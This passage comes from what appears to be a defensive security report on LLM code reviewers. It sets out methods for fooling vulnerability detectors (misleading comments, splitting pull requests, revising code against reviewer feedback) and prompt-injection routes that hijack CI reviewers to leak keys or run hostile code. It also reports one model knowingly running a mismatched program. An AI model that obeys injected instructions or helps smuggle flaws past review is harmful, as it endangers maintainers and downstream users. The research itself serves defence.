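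*SoK* (2025), which compared six LLMs with an older kind of classifier, found no link between a model's accuracy on ordinary code and how well it handles such edits. Training may be part of the reason. According to *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026), detectors trained to give a label without explicit reasoning score well on traditional datasets but do noticeably worse when somebody rewrites the code without changing its behaviour. However, *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that some transformations improved detection, because they removed cues that had been misleading the model.

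An attacker can also leave the flaw unchanged and distract the reviewer with other code. In *Make a Feint to the East While Attacking in the West*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) add snippets that draw the model's attention away from the vulnerable lines. Defenders have tried decoys too. RedHerring, described in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), plants code that looks exploitable in order to waste the time of agents searching a repository for vulnerabilities. It adapts each decoy to the project's own data types and naming, so an agent that learns to skip such code will also skip real flaws that resemble it. A malicious contributor could in principle use the same trick to use up a reviewer's budget.

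### Malicious code beside genuine work

In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) tested more recent models on whole pull requests. They used Claude Code to plant 208 new vulnerabilities in ten real projects, nearly all written in Python. They kept a vulnerability only if an exploit worked on the altered project but not on the original, and the project's own tests still passed. They split each attack into two to eight parts, usually two or three, and confirmed that the exploit failed if any part was missing.

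The reviewers saw every attack in four forms: one pull request, several pull requests, several with 16 genuine pull requests in between, and several that each combined malicious code with a genuine change under a single plausible description. The table shows how often a reviewer identified the planted vulnerability.

| Model | Reviewer | One pull request | Split | Split, with genuine ones between | Split, each part combined with genuine work |
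|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 79% | 79% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Code | 67% | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Copilot | 64% | 65% | 59% | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Copilot | 61% | 62% | 56% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | OpenCodeReview | 56% | 60% | 55% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenCodeReview | 42% | 47% | 34% | 29% |

Splitting an attack didn't help the attacker by itself, perhaps because the reviewer got several chances to notice something. Combining each part with genuine work lowered detection by another 10 to 18 percentage points. The genuine code and the reassuring description always arrived together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered detection. Wang and colleagues ran each combination once, so small differences between combinations may be due to chance.

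In one case, two changes to a "trust this browser" feature let a stolen cookie keep working after the owner reset their password. The reviewer described both changes accurately, but called them deliberate trade-offs between security and convenience and raised no security concern.

How a team gives changes to its reviewer can matter more than how the attacker packages them. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model, the three tools found 50% to 60% of attacks when they reviewed the pull requests, including 24 genuine ones, one at a time. They found 16% to 22% when they reviewed all the pull requests in a single prompt. A team that reviews a whole release at once to save money would be in the second situation.

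### Repairing only what the reviewer reported

The attacker in *PRWeaver* prepares everything in advance and doesn't revise a change that the reviewer rejects. In October 2026, Gong and colleagues studied an attacker who does revise rejected changes. They searched a database of 11,873 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities for cases in which both the vulnerable and the repaired version still ran properly, and found 324 candidates. After limiting how many could share a weakness type or repository, they had 159 flaws from 132 repositories, including one from another collection. Of these flaws, 72 were in JavaScript packages for Node and 38 were in Go.

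Each test began with a pull request that put an old vulnerability back into the code, under a neutral title and description. The reviewer examined it, with the option of running the code, and either approved it or asked for changes. If the reviewer asked for changes, the attacker, an AI agent, read the objection and revised the code. Before the new version went to the reviewer, a separate evaluator agent checked that it was still exploitable. If the original exploit no longer worked, the evaluator could adapt it, but the adapted exploit had to violate the same security requirement.

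One case was a small package that serves files from a chosen folder over the web. An old flaw in the check meant to keep visitors inside that folder let them reach files in neighbouring folders. The reviewer found the flaw and asked for a proper boundary check. New descriptions and comments didn't win approval, because the faulty check was still there. The attacker who could revise code added the boundary check. The reviewer then sent requests to the server, saw that it refused the bad paths and still served legitimate files, and approved the change. But the new check looked only at the text of the requested path, and the evaluator fetched a file from outside the folder by a route that didn't show up in that text.

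The reviewer's tests correctly showed that the reported problem was gone, but the reviewer mistook this for proof that the server was safe. The same could happen with the null pointer. Suppose the pull request that adds `is_admin` also adds `is_owner`, which calls `find_user` without a null check too. If the reviewer reports only `is_admin`, the attacker can add the check there, and an unregistered name will still crash the service through `is_owner`.

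In another case, the reviewer objected to a text-matching pattern that took far too long on certain inputs. The attacker replaced it with ordinary loops that were also too slow. The reviewer confirmed that the pattern was gone and approved the change without timing the new code.

The table gives the results for all of the experiments on code revision. "Text" means the title and description.

| Reviewer's model | What the attacker sees | What the attacker can edit | Successes out of 159 | 95% interval |
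|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Verdict, location, explanation | Code | 33 (20.8%) | 15.2–27.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Verdict, location, explanation | Code | 25 (15.7%) | 10.9–22.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | Verdict | Code | 19 (11.9%) | 7.8–17.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | Verdict, location | Code | 25 (15.7%) | 10.9–22.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | Verdict, location, explanation | Code, text | 41 (25.8%) | 19.6–33.1% |
| Sonnet 5 | Verdict, location, explanation | Code, replies | 36 (22.6%) | 16.8–29.7% |
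| Sonnet 5 | Verdict, location, explanation | Code, text, replies | 70 (44.0%) | 36.5–51.8% |

Code revision beat every rerun text and comment attack against both reviewers, and all the differences are statistically significant. The gap between the two reviewers, 33 against 25, is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is harder to fool, because their intervals overlap widely and the reviewers differed in software as well as model.

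Ten of the attacks that succeeded against Sonnet 5 needed no feedback. Another 12 succeeded in the second round, after a single objection, and 11 in the remaining three rounds. A limit of two or three reviews per pull request would therefore have stopped only some of these attacks.

### What the reviewer's feedback is worth

The attacker's successes rose from 19 to 25 to 33 as it saw more of the feedback. Gong and colleagues compared these results case by case with McNemar's test, which Thornton also used, and corrected for multiple comparisons.

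| Comparison | Successes gained | Successes lost | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only → verdict and location | 8 | 2 | No |
| Verdict and location → full feedback | 10 | 2 | No |
| Verdict only → full feedback | 14 | 0 | Yes |

In the last comparison, all 14 changed cases went the same way, which gives

p = 2 / 2¹⁴ ≈ 0.0001,

which stays below 0.001 after the correction. For the step from location to full feedback, p is about 0.04 before correction and about 0.08 after it. So the experiment supports the claim that location and explanation together help an attacker. It doesn't show how much each contributes.

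Differences in token use make the size of the gain less certain. The runs with full feedback used 826 million tokens, the small units of text that models process, while the verdict-only runs used 113 million and the location runs 96 million. The paper's main text doesn't explain why. If the attacker did less work when it had less feedback, some of its extra failures may reflect less effort rather than less information.

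All 19 attacks that succeeded with verdict-only feedback also succeeded with full feedback. Models vary from run to run, so one would expect a few of them to fail. When the attacker became able to reply to the reviewer, for instance, 16 of its 33 earlier successes became failures. The feedback experiments may have reused some of the same runs, which might also explain the low token counts, but this is a guess.

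### What wider editing rights add

With code alone, the attacker succeeded in 33 cases. Adding the title and description raised this to 41, and adding replies instead raised it to 36, but neither increase is statistically significant. With all three, the attacker succeeded in 70 cases, gaining 50 and losing 13 compared with code alone, a significant increase (p < 0.001).

Gong and colleagues report significance tests only against the code-only result, not between full access and code plus text. McNemar's test on the totals for those two conditions, 70 to 41, would give p < 0.01 even under the least favourable assumption, that no case succeeded under both. Being able to use text and replies together therefore seems to help more than text alone.

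Full access also did better than trying each kind of attack separately. Together, code revision and the rerun text and comment attacks succeeded in 45 different cases, 25 fewer than full access.

One example suggests that an attacker's explanation can lead a reviewer to skip necessary checks. The reviewer had to decide whether a JavaScript package protected an internal object from tampering. The attacker guarded one of two paths to the object and claimed in the pull request that existing code protected the other. The claim was false because the existing code checked a different value from the one the program later used. When the attacker could revise only the code, the reviewer found the unprotected path. When the attacker also supplied the explanation, the reviewer accepted the change without tracing which value each path checked.

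A false claim may be easier to believe when it sits beside a real repair. In the text-only reruns, the reviewer received a new argument for ignoring an unchanged fault, whereas here it received a visible improvement with a false claim about the remaining risk. This matters to deployers even if text-only attacks now rarely work, because most contributors can edit the text and the code together.

### A known flaw, a working exploit and a single run

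The attacker in these experiments started with a flaw it knew was exploitable, and it never spent a review round on harmless code. When a revision accidentally fixed the vulnerability, the evaluator sent it back, and the attacker could try again before the reviewer saw anything. An attacker without an exploit would submit some harmless revisions without realising they were harmless. Gong and colleagues didn't test this kind of attacker, so there is no figure for how much having the exploit helps.

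A working exploit may not be hard for an attacker to get, though. In *PRWeaver*, Claude Code wrote both the vulnerabilities and the exploits, and 208 of its attacks passed every check. An attacker with a similar agent could plant a new flaw and test it privately before opening a pull request.

Using old, public vulnerabilities may have made the reviewers look better than they are. The reviewers couldn't look up the official fixes, but their models may have learned about some of them in training. A newly invented flaw wouldn't give them that advantage.

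The evaluator was an AI agent and could have mistakenly counted a genuine repair as a successful attack. To check for such mistakes, a researcher judged the 33 approved attacks and the 33 corresponding official fixes without knowing which was which. The researcher was unsure about two and agreed with the evaluator on 61 of the other 64. This is reassuring about the code-only successes against Sonnet 5, but the check included no other successes.

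Gong and colleagues ran each condition once. This doesn't undermine the significant differences, because McNemar's test allows for chance changes in individual cases, but the 33 are not necessarily a fixed list of flaws that Sonnet 5 misses. An attacker with full access can do everything a code-only attacker can, yet it failed in 13 of the cases that the code-only attacker won, and some of those failures were probably due to chance.

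An attacker who can try more than once benefits from this kind of luck. At least one of the code-only and full-access runs succeeded in 83 of the 159 cases, or 52%. A contributor who rehearses on a private copy of the reviewer can keep the best of several runs, so 44% isn't an upper limit on what the same attacker could do with more time. The feedback and editing experiments used only Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, so the increases may be smaller with another model.

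### Withholding explanations

If explanations help attackers, a project could stop giving them. Gong and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the reviewer gives full feedback on ordinary problems but withholds the location and explanation once it finds something that affects security.

Withholding explanations would also hurt honest contributors. In the earlier experiment that Gong and colleagues cite, explanations raised the share of rejected patches that coding agents repaired from 8% to 21%. Suppose a project rejects 1,000 pull requests, 10 of them hostile. Based on the two experiments, showing only the verdict would prevent about one successful attack and stop about 130 honest patches from being repaired. This estimate is rough because the experiments used different tasks and a human contributor can ask a maintainer what went wrong. One exploitable change might still do more harm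 than 130 abandoned patches in a widely used library, though probably not in a small internal tool.

Withholding explanations only for security problems would spare most contributors, but it would affect those who have made a dangerous mistake and need to know what it is. It would also do little against an attacker who tests code on a private copy of the reviewer. Withholding explanations makes more sense when outsiders can't buy or install the reviewer and contributors have another way to get help.

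## Checking whether a submission can take over the reviewer

An attacker who takes over an agentic reviewer can do more than get one flawed function approved. For example, the attacker could steal a key that may still work long after the pull request closes.

An agentic reviewer consists of a model and a harness. The harness is the software that turns the model's output into commands, file reads and web requests, and decides which to allow. Elad Meged, an engineer at the security company Novee, attacked the harnesses of three major vendors. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he says that prompt injection was only how he delivered the attacks, and that they worked because of trust decisions in the harness. One component approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output because that was the default. Either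 decision might be reasonable alone, but together they could leak secrets to an outsider. A deployer should therefore assume that a submission has already taken control of the model, and work out what the harness would let it do.

### What each kind of harm requires

| Harm | What the attacker's text has to reach |
|---|---|
| Leaking a secret | A secret the reviewer can read, and an outlet the attacker can see |
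| Altering the repository | Permission to change files, or to change something that a later job uses |
| Forging the report | The account or component that posts the review |
| Taking over the machine | The ability to run commands outside a sandbox |

An attacker without write access to a repository can sometimes alter it through a bot. Microsoft (2026) found somebody testing hostile issues on a copy of a large documentation project, where a bot handled new issues. One issue, whose author had no write access, caused the bot to open a pull request that added a malicious script to the project's web pages. A maintainer or an automated job would still have had to merge the change.

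### Tracing paths from text to privilege

The first step is to list every text source the reviewer reads. The list of what an attacker can change is a good start, but an agent also finds other material, such as documentation, web pages and files left by earlier jobs. The analyst should look at the raw text, because Microsoft also found instructions in HTML comments, which a model reads even though a browser doesn't display them. The list should also include plugins. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that let a plugin's owner replace the plugin with malicious code even when the user had pinned a specific version.

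The check next covers every privilege the reviewer holds, including any it doesn't need. For example, Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside GitHub's build service, ran shell commands in a sandbox with the credentials removed, but its file-reading tool worked outside that sandbox. Microsoft used the tool to read the project's Anthropic key and reported the flaw on 29 April 2026. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128 on 5 May.

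Some privileges show up only in a real run. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on live, disposable GitHub repositories and found that the standard step for downloading project code left the job's access token in a file the agent could read. It also compared three simulators with live results on 69 possible attack routes, 14 of which worked. The best simulator missed 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted success for eight of the other 55. The other two missed all 14 because they had no equivalent of the files and settings on a real build machine.

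The third list covers every place the reviewer can write, including comments, commits, logs, caches and temporary files. It also includes any web request, since even a request to an approved site can carry data out.

The analyst then joins the lists, looking for routes from untrusted text to a privilege and on to somewhere that matters. Meged's advice is to follow the agent's output, and anything else it can influence, into any later stage that has different privileges. Suppose the volunteers who maintain the small C library let their reviewer run code and push minor fixes. They might find these paths:

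| Text from a stranger | Privilege it could reach | Where the result goes | How to break the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull-request description | Reading the model provider's key | The public review comment | Keep the key outside the job |
| Linked issue | A token that can push to the main branch | AGENTS.md, which later reviews load | Give the job a read-only token |
| Submitted code that the reviewer runs | Writing to a shared build cache | The next release | Stop release jobs from using that cache |

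### Who can start a review

Some workflows run whenever anyone opens a pull request or an issue, while others run only when a trusted member asks for a review. In the first kind, a stranger can choose the text and when the workflow runs, and can repeat the attack without anyone's help.

GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` trigger withholds secrets from jobs run on a fork's pull request, but an LLM reviewer normally needs a secret key to call its model. Isbarov and colleagues had to switch Google's sample workflow to `pull_request_target` to make secrets available to pull requests from forks. A public project that wants automatic reviews of strangers' code faces the same choice, and the configuration that allows them also tends to leave the project more exposed to attack.

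Isbarov and colleagues tried 11 attack scenarios on workflows built around Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, and at least one high-severity attack worked against each. In the most serious attacks, the stranger put an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the pull request. The job checked out the proposed change, and the agent loaded the file with the authority of the operator's instructions before the review began. Recent models increasingly resist orders in a pull-request description, but the instruction file gets around that resistance. Each scenario gave the same outcome in all five runs on GitHub. The researchers designed the scenarios to examine particular weaknesses, so the results show that these attacks are possible but not how many projects are exposed to them. Their GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention the Claude Code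 Action.

A project can require that the account starting the job has write access, but this check can fail. Claude Code Action's check let GitHub apps through regardless of their permissions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* explains that the check treated any account with a bot's name as if an administrator had installed it, but anyone can register an app and use it to open an issue on a public repository. RyotaK (2026), who found the flaw, says in *Poisoning Claude Code* that an attacker could have compromised any repository that used the workflow, including Anthropic's, and that attackers had exploited related misconfigurations before he published.

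One of those mistakes was switching off the check. Tenki, which sells a code reviewer, points out that Anthropic's own example workflow for sorting issues let any user trigger it.

The text can also change after the check. Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a collaborator who is allowed to organise issues but not to start Claude. The collaborator could wait for a maintainer to authorise a run and then get new text into it.

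Even a perfect check verifies only who started the job. If a maintainer requests a review of a stranger's pull request, the check passes and the model receives the stranger's text. Isbarov and colleagues say manual approval has the same limit, since it blocks the attack only if the maintainer withholds it. eSecurity Planet sensibly recommends requiring such approval before an outsider's workflow gets secrets, but the person approving has to read what the model will read, including hidden comments.

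### From a pull-request title to the project's keys

"Comment and Control", an attack that the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed in April 2026, took very few steps. The attacker wrote a prompt injection in a pull-request title, issue or comment, and the agent then put the stolen credentials in a comment or commit. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* notes that the attacker therefore needed no server of their own. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Guan, working with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, confirmed the attack on Claude Code Security Review, Gemini CLI Action and GitHub Copilot Agent.

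Claude Code Security Review is the closest of the three to the reviewers in earlier experiments. According to Guan's account, which ThreatCluster reposted, this reviewer copied a submission's title into the prompt unchanged, set no limits on the agent's tools and passed along the job's environment variables. An outside contributor could therefore use the title to reach the secrets that the maintainers had configured for the agent. Gemini CLI Action published its own model key after reading text disguised as a trusted part of the prompt. GitHub had further protected Copilot Agent, which writes code and opens pull requests, by filtering the environment, scanning output for secrets and restricting network access, but Guan got past all three defences.

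Google paid a bounty of $1,337 and credited the researchers. But according to an article from The Register that ThreatCluster reposted, the vendors issued no public advisories or CVEs (the catalogue numbers security teams use to track known flaws), and some users remained on vulnerable versions. Without an advisory, a deployer can't easily tell which release fixed which flaw. Anyone using one of these agents should update it, then log a prompt and the job's environment to check whether the job still contains both a stranger's text and a secret.

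### Running the code under review

An attacker can also reach the reviewer through a third-party library, without opening a pull request. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* covers a demonstration that Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, published on 8 July 2026. They modified a copy of geopy, a Python library. Their additions included a malicious program that looked like one of the library's own security checks, and documentation that recommended running it. When asked to do security testing on the library, both Claude Code and Codex ran the program on the host machine.

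According to the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, a library's maintainer could write the hostile text, and so could somebody who had compromised the library or its published package. The text got the agent to run a command without asking the user. In the modes that Khlaaf and Milanov tested, an automatic classifier decides which commands need human approval, and it didn't stop this one.

The attack, developed for Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked unchanged with Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In some runs, Opus 4.8 noticed that the program didn't match its supposed source code and ran it anyway. The brief reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate, so it doesn't show how often a typical review would go wrong. A cruder attempt was less successful. The maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, planted an order for agents to delete its tests, which Claude Code detected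 but some other agents didn't.

Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's disclosure policy covers the attack. Khlaaf and Milanov told both companies about it anyway, and their brief reports no fix. They believe no fix is possible at the level of the model. They also doubt that human approval would help much, because people who see frequent requests get into the habit of approving them.

They recommend that no agent should read untrusted data if it can run arbitrary code, if it has access to sensitive systems, or if people use its output for security decisions. The demonstration supports the first two conditions fairly directly. The third would rule out nearly all LLM review of outside code, including review by a model with no tools. The experiment tested agents that run commands, so it provides little evidence about models without tools.

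### Approvals that later stages inherit

Meged's attacks took longer routes, in which one stage of a job relied on a decision made in an earlier stage. He tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged demonstrated the attacks live at the Black Hat security conference in August. The hostile text came from public issues, which anyone with an account can normally open.

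| Agent | What the text reached | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Code execution on the build machine and access tokens, and later a way to send data out through an approved site | Bounties, several patches and a CVE |
| Gemini CLI | Actions that the operator's settings should have blocked, and credentials | The maximum severity score of 10.0, and new trust rules for runs without a person present |
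| Codex | Stored instructions that a second run picked up as trusted | A mitigation |

SC Media and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* give most of these details. SC Media adds that more than 100 public repositories had similar set-ups, but PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* says nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation at the time of disclosure.

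Each of Anthropic's patches closed the hole Meged had reported, but he could see from each one where the new boundary was. By the last round he was extracting secrets without contacting a server of his own, writing anything or leaving a log entry. Deployers should therefore assume that a vendor's fix for a flaw like this closes only one path. Meged would prefer harnesses to check again at the point of use. A command that only reads a file is harmless until its output goes to a public page, so the component that publishes the output should run its own check.

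### Limiting what a captured reviewer can do

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which says that a workflow shouldn't combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or communicate externally. A model that reviews strangers' code always takes untrusted input, so under this rule it can have at most one of the other two.

Removing secrets from the review job is usually the better choice, because Meged's last attack shows how hard it is to find and block every outlet. The model provider's key is harder to remove, but an operator can keep it in a separate service that forwards requests to the model, so the review job never holds it. A captured reviewer could still run up a bill through that service, so it needs a spending limit. Where a key has to stay in the job, Microsoft advises using a different one for each workflow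 and watching for unusual use.

A read-only token stops the reviewer from pushing code or changing issues directly, but it doesn't keep a private repository's source secret, because the reviewer can still read it. The operator also has to check whether the job can obtain a stronger token. According to Tenki, Claude Code Action exchanges proof of the workflow's identity for a token that can write to code, issues and pull requests. Restricting only the token that GitHub supplies wouldn't prevent that exchange.

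Isolated execution means running the agent in a disposable container or virtual machine with little or no network access. This protects the host and neighbouring jobs from a malicious program like the one in the geopy test. The isolation has to cover every tool, because Microsoft got its key through the one tool outside the sandbox. Each stage should also start with a clean workspace so that it can't inherit planted instructions. The AI Now Institute argues that sandboxes aren't enough, and cites two vulnerabilities found in Claude Code's sandbox in 2026. But its demonstration didn't attempt an escape, and an attacker would need a second flaw to escape.

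The last measure is to have a separate component post the results. The reviewer writes its findings to a file, and a small program without a language model checks the format and posts them with a token that the reviewer never sees. The captured reviewer then can't merge code, edit other people's comments or post wherever it likes. How much it can leak depends on what the program accepts. If a report contains only a verdict and a line number in a 1,000-line change, it can carry at most

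log₂(2 × 1,000) ≈ 11 bits,

so sending out a random 160-bit key would take at least 15 reviews. A free-text explanation could carry the whole key at once. Scanning the explanation for secrets helps with careless leaks, but Microsoft got an altered key past GitHub's scanner. A team that wants explanations therefore has all the more reason to keep secrets away from the reviewer.

These measures protect keys, files and machines, but the reviewer can still be wrong about `is_admin` with all of them in place. If a hidden instruction causes it to write "safe", the posting program will publish the report because it is correctly formatted. If the reviewer shares a sandbox with the code under test, that code could also alter the test results before the reviewer reads them. Running the submission in a second sandbox prevents this, but the submission still controls its own output. A reviewer that accepts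 a printed "all tests passed" as proof can reach the wrong conclusion without anyone taking it over.

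## Choosing defences and knowing what each assumes

Keeping secrets and write access away from the reviewer limits what an attacker can steal, but the reviewer can still approve `is_admin` with its null pointer. Defences that protect the verdict range from an extra paragraph in the prompt to an exploit run before each approval. Most tests of these defences used only vulnerable code, so a defence that made the reviewer flag everything would have scored perfectly.

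### Warning the reviewer

Adding a warning to the prompt takes almost no extra computation. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested two warnings against their comment attack. The first told the detector to treat every comment as untrusted and to judge only the code. The second also told it to reach a verdict from the code first, and to change that verdict only if it found a genuine mistake. The attacker then had five rounds to revise its comments against the defended detector. The table shows what percentage of the flaws caught in plain code eventually got past each detector. The last row shows a defence that takes more computation, in which a separate call to the detector first analyses the code without comments.

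| Defence | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 | 91.2 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Distrust comments | 93.9 | 93.8 | 42.3 | 99.0 |
| Judge the code first | 91.3 | 92.9 | 48.6 | 100.0 |
| Separate code-only pass | 49.6 | 0.0 | 49.5 | 96.2 |

The warnings roughly halved the attack's success against Vul-RAG but made little difference to the other three. The detectors' output often cited the policy and called the comment untrusted, but still used the comment. Later output from OpenVul and VulTrial restated the comment's claim as an established fact.

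Testing the second warning only with old comments would have greatly overstated its effectiveness. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru replayed comments written for the undefended OpenVul, the warning cut the attack's success rate from 81.7% to 51.3%. When the attacker could revise the comments, the rate rose to 91.3%.

Shahriar and colleagues tested two warnings about metadata. In the weaker one, they told the model to ignore metadata in general. In the stronger one, they named the fields and warned that the person submitting the code might have written them. The attack combined a forged author, a reassuring description and fake check results, all fixed in advance. The table shows the percentage of previously caught flaws that each model then passed as safe.

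| Model | No warning | Weaker warning | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 97.2 | 87.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.9 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 88.7 | 87.0 | 67.8 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 74.7 | 64.3 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.5 | 27.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.1 | 17.6 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.8 | 20.9 | 24.6 |

The same warning paragraph that helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini made Claude easier to fool. Claude had also resisted the combined attack better than the reassuring description alone, which succeeded 33.0% of the time. Perhaps Claude treated the many reassurances as a reason for suspicion, and the warning then told it to disregard them. That is a guess, but the result is a good reason to test a warning on each model before using it there.

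These figures don't show whether the warnings improved the models' judgement or just made them flag more code. Shahriar and colleagues saw the second effect when they changed the task description. Asking models to look for violations of secure-coding guidelines, without mentioning an attacker, raised detection in C and C++ by 16 percentage points on average, but false alarms rose by even more in seven of the eight models.

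Thornton also tested a sceptical prompt on five commercial models. Misleading comments coincided with 14 new misses under the ordinary prompt, four under an instruction to distrust comments, and ten under a fixed procedure for tracing data through the program. But the comments had no measurable overall effect to begin with, so the drop from 14 to four is weak evidence that the instruction protects against an attack that works.

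### Keeping the text away from the reviewer

Withholding the pull-request text worked in *When AI Agrees Too Much* because text can't persuade a reviewer that never receives it. A deployer who copies this defence has to keep such text out of the reviewer's tool results as well as its prompt. Commit messages stay in the repository's history, where an agent that can run git commands may read them.

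Withholding the description also deprives the reviewer of information about what the change is supposed to do. The reviewer can't detect, for example, that a safety check claimed in the description is missing from the code. Gong and colleagues want AI companies to train models to detect such mismatches, but a model can do this only if it is given both the description and the code.

**Stripping comments.** Thornton compared four models' detection rates on code with misleading comments and on code with all comments removed. Detection rose from 94.0% to 96.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91.9% to 95.9% for GPT-5.2 when the comments were removed. It fell from 93.0% to 89.0% for DeepSeek Chat and from 92.0% to 91.0% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. Thornton concludes that stripping takes away context that weaker models need, and advises against it.

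However, the two sets of scores don't cover the same cases. The undefended scores come from 75 to 100 programs per model, each reviewed once. The defence tests used 4,646 reviews across four models and four defences, or about 290 for each combination. Each combination may have covered two kinds of comment on all 100 programs and the three elaborate kinds on the first 30, which would total exactly 290. Those first 30 programs were easier than the rest.

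Stripping turns every version of a program back into the same bare code, so it's possible to work out what score to expect if stripping does nothing else. Claude Opus 4.6 had caught 95 of the 100 bare programs, including all of the first 30, which gives

(95 + 95 + 3 × 30) / 290 = 96.6%.

Its actual score was 96.9%, so nearly all the apparent improvement comes from counting the easy programs more often. DeepSeek's drop is also unconvincing, because it had scored 89.0% on bare code to begin with and the "context" that stripping removed was the attacker's false comments. The experiment gives little reason either to strip comments or to keep them.

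**Filtering comments.** Wu and Nita-Rotaru used a second language model to decide which comments the visible code could confirm, and deleted the others before detection. The attack then succeeded at rates of 0.4% to 2.8%, depending on the detector. Only VulnLLM-R's 0.0% with the separate code-only pass looks better, but the rates in that table measure something different. A rate of 0.4% is too low to be a share of Vul-RAG's 111 functions, since one success would be 0.9%, so the filtering rates must count comments. Each function was tested with ten finished comments, one in each style, so OpenVul's 2.5% could mean that anywhere from 2.5% to 25% of functions had at least one comment that worked.

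The attacker also never rewrote a comment to get past the filter. The filter is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so it may have weaknesses like the detector's. Wu and Nita-Rotaru cite earlier work in which defences of this kind became much weaker once attackers optimised against them. The filter may also cause false alarms by deleting true comments. For example, if every caller of `is_admin` rejects unregistered names but the callers are in another file, the filter will delete the comment that says so.

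**Making the code-only verdict final.** In the last row of the first table, the detector received its own analysis of the comment-free code before it read the commented version. VulnLLM-R followed that analysis every time. VulTrial followed it much less often because its later stages, which are designed to challenge earlier conclusions, let the comment overturn the code-only result. Vul-RAG ran a new search for past cases afterwards, which could supply new grounds for reversing the verdict.

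In each detector, the stage that had read the comment made the final decision. Thornton tested a rule without this weakness, which was to review the code twice, with and without comments, and report a flaw if either review finds one. In the notation used earlier,

verdict = max(f_θ(C, S), f_θ(C₀, S₀)),

where S₀ is the code without comments and C₀ is the prompt without the submitter's text. Thornton removed only comments, but the rule works for pull-request text as well. An attacker who can edit only text has no influence over the second term, so any flaw that the model finds in the bare code stays flagged.

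The exception is random variation, since a second review of the same bare code might miss the flaw. A team can prevent this by storing the code-only verdict until the executable code changes, so that resubmitting with a new comment doesn't trigger another code-only review. The rule requires a second model call and probably causes some extra false alarms, because a true comment can no longer clear a mistaken warning. Thornton reports 96.1% detection with the rule on the same uneven mix of programs, but didn't measure false alarms.

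None of this helps against an attacker who changes the code, because the code-only review then reads the attacker's work too.

### Cross-checking with static analysis

A static analyser with a suitable rule will flag the missing null check in `is_admin` regardless of the comments. Thornton put such findings into the prompt and asked the reviewer to verify them. This had the highest detection rate of the four defences, 96.9% across the four models, and Thornton recommends it first.

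The 96.9% detection rate for static analysis has the same problem of unequal cases, and another of Thornton's defences shows how much that matters. It searched comments for about 30 suspicious patterns and warned the model when it found one. By Thornton's count, this recovered none of the flaws that the undefended models had missed, yet its detection rate was 95.1%, higher than any of the four models scored without a defence. A defence that recovers no missed flaws can't raise the detection rate on the same cases. Static analysis scored only 1.8 points higher than this comment search.

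Thornton also reports that static analysis recovered 27 of 57 earlier misses. But these models' undefended scores imply only 27 misses in total (6, 7, 8 and 6), so the 57 must include cases from elsewhere.

The choice of programs is a bigger problem. Thornton had confirmed that static-analysis tools could detect the flaw in every one. A team that blocked whatever those tools flagged would have caught all 100, slightly more than the models caught when given the findings. The test shows that models usually accept a correct hint, but not how they do when the analyser has no rule for the flaw. Gong and colleagues' flaws are a better guide, since they weren't chosen for being detectable by static analysis. Their reviewer had to run static analysis on the changed files and couldn't approve while a confirmed finding was unresolved. It stopped 20 of 33 attacks that had beaten ordinary review.

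The analyser's findings should reach the reviewer through a channel that the submitter can't write to, because fake reports from named tools were among the most persuasive comments in Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests. It may also be safer not to tell the reviewer when the analyser finds nothing. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests on C and C++, a statement that automated analysis had marked the code safe lowered detection by 18.4 points for Qwen3 Coder and 12.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A milder statement, that the code had passed its pre-merge checks, lowered it by 4.6 and 2.3 points.

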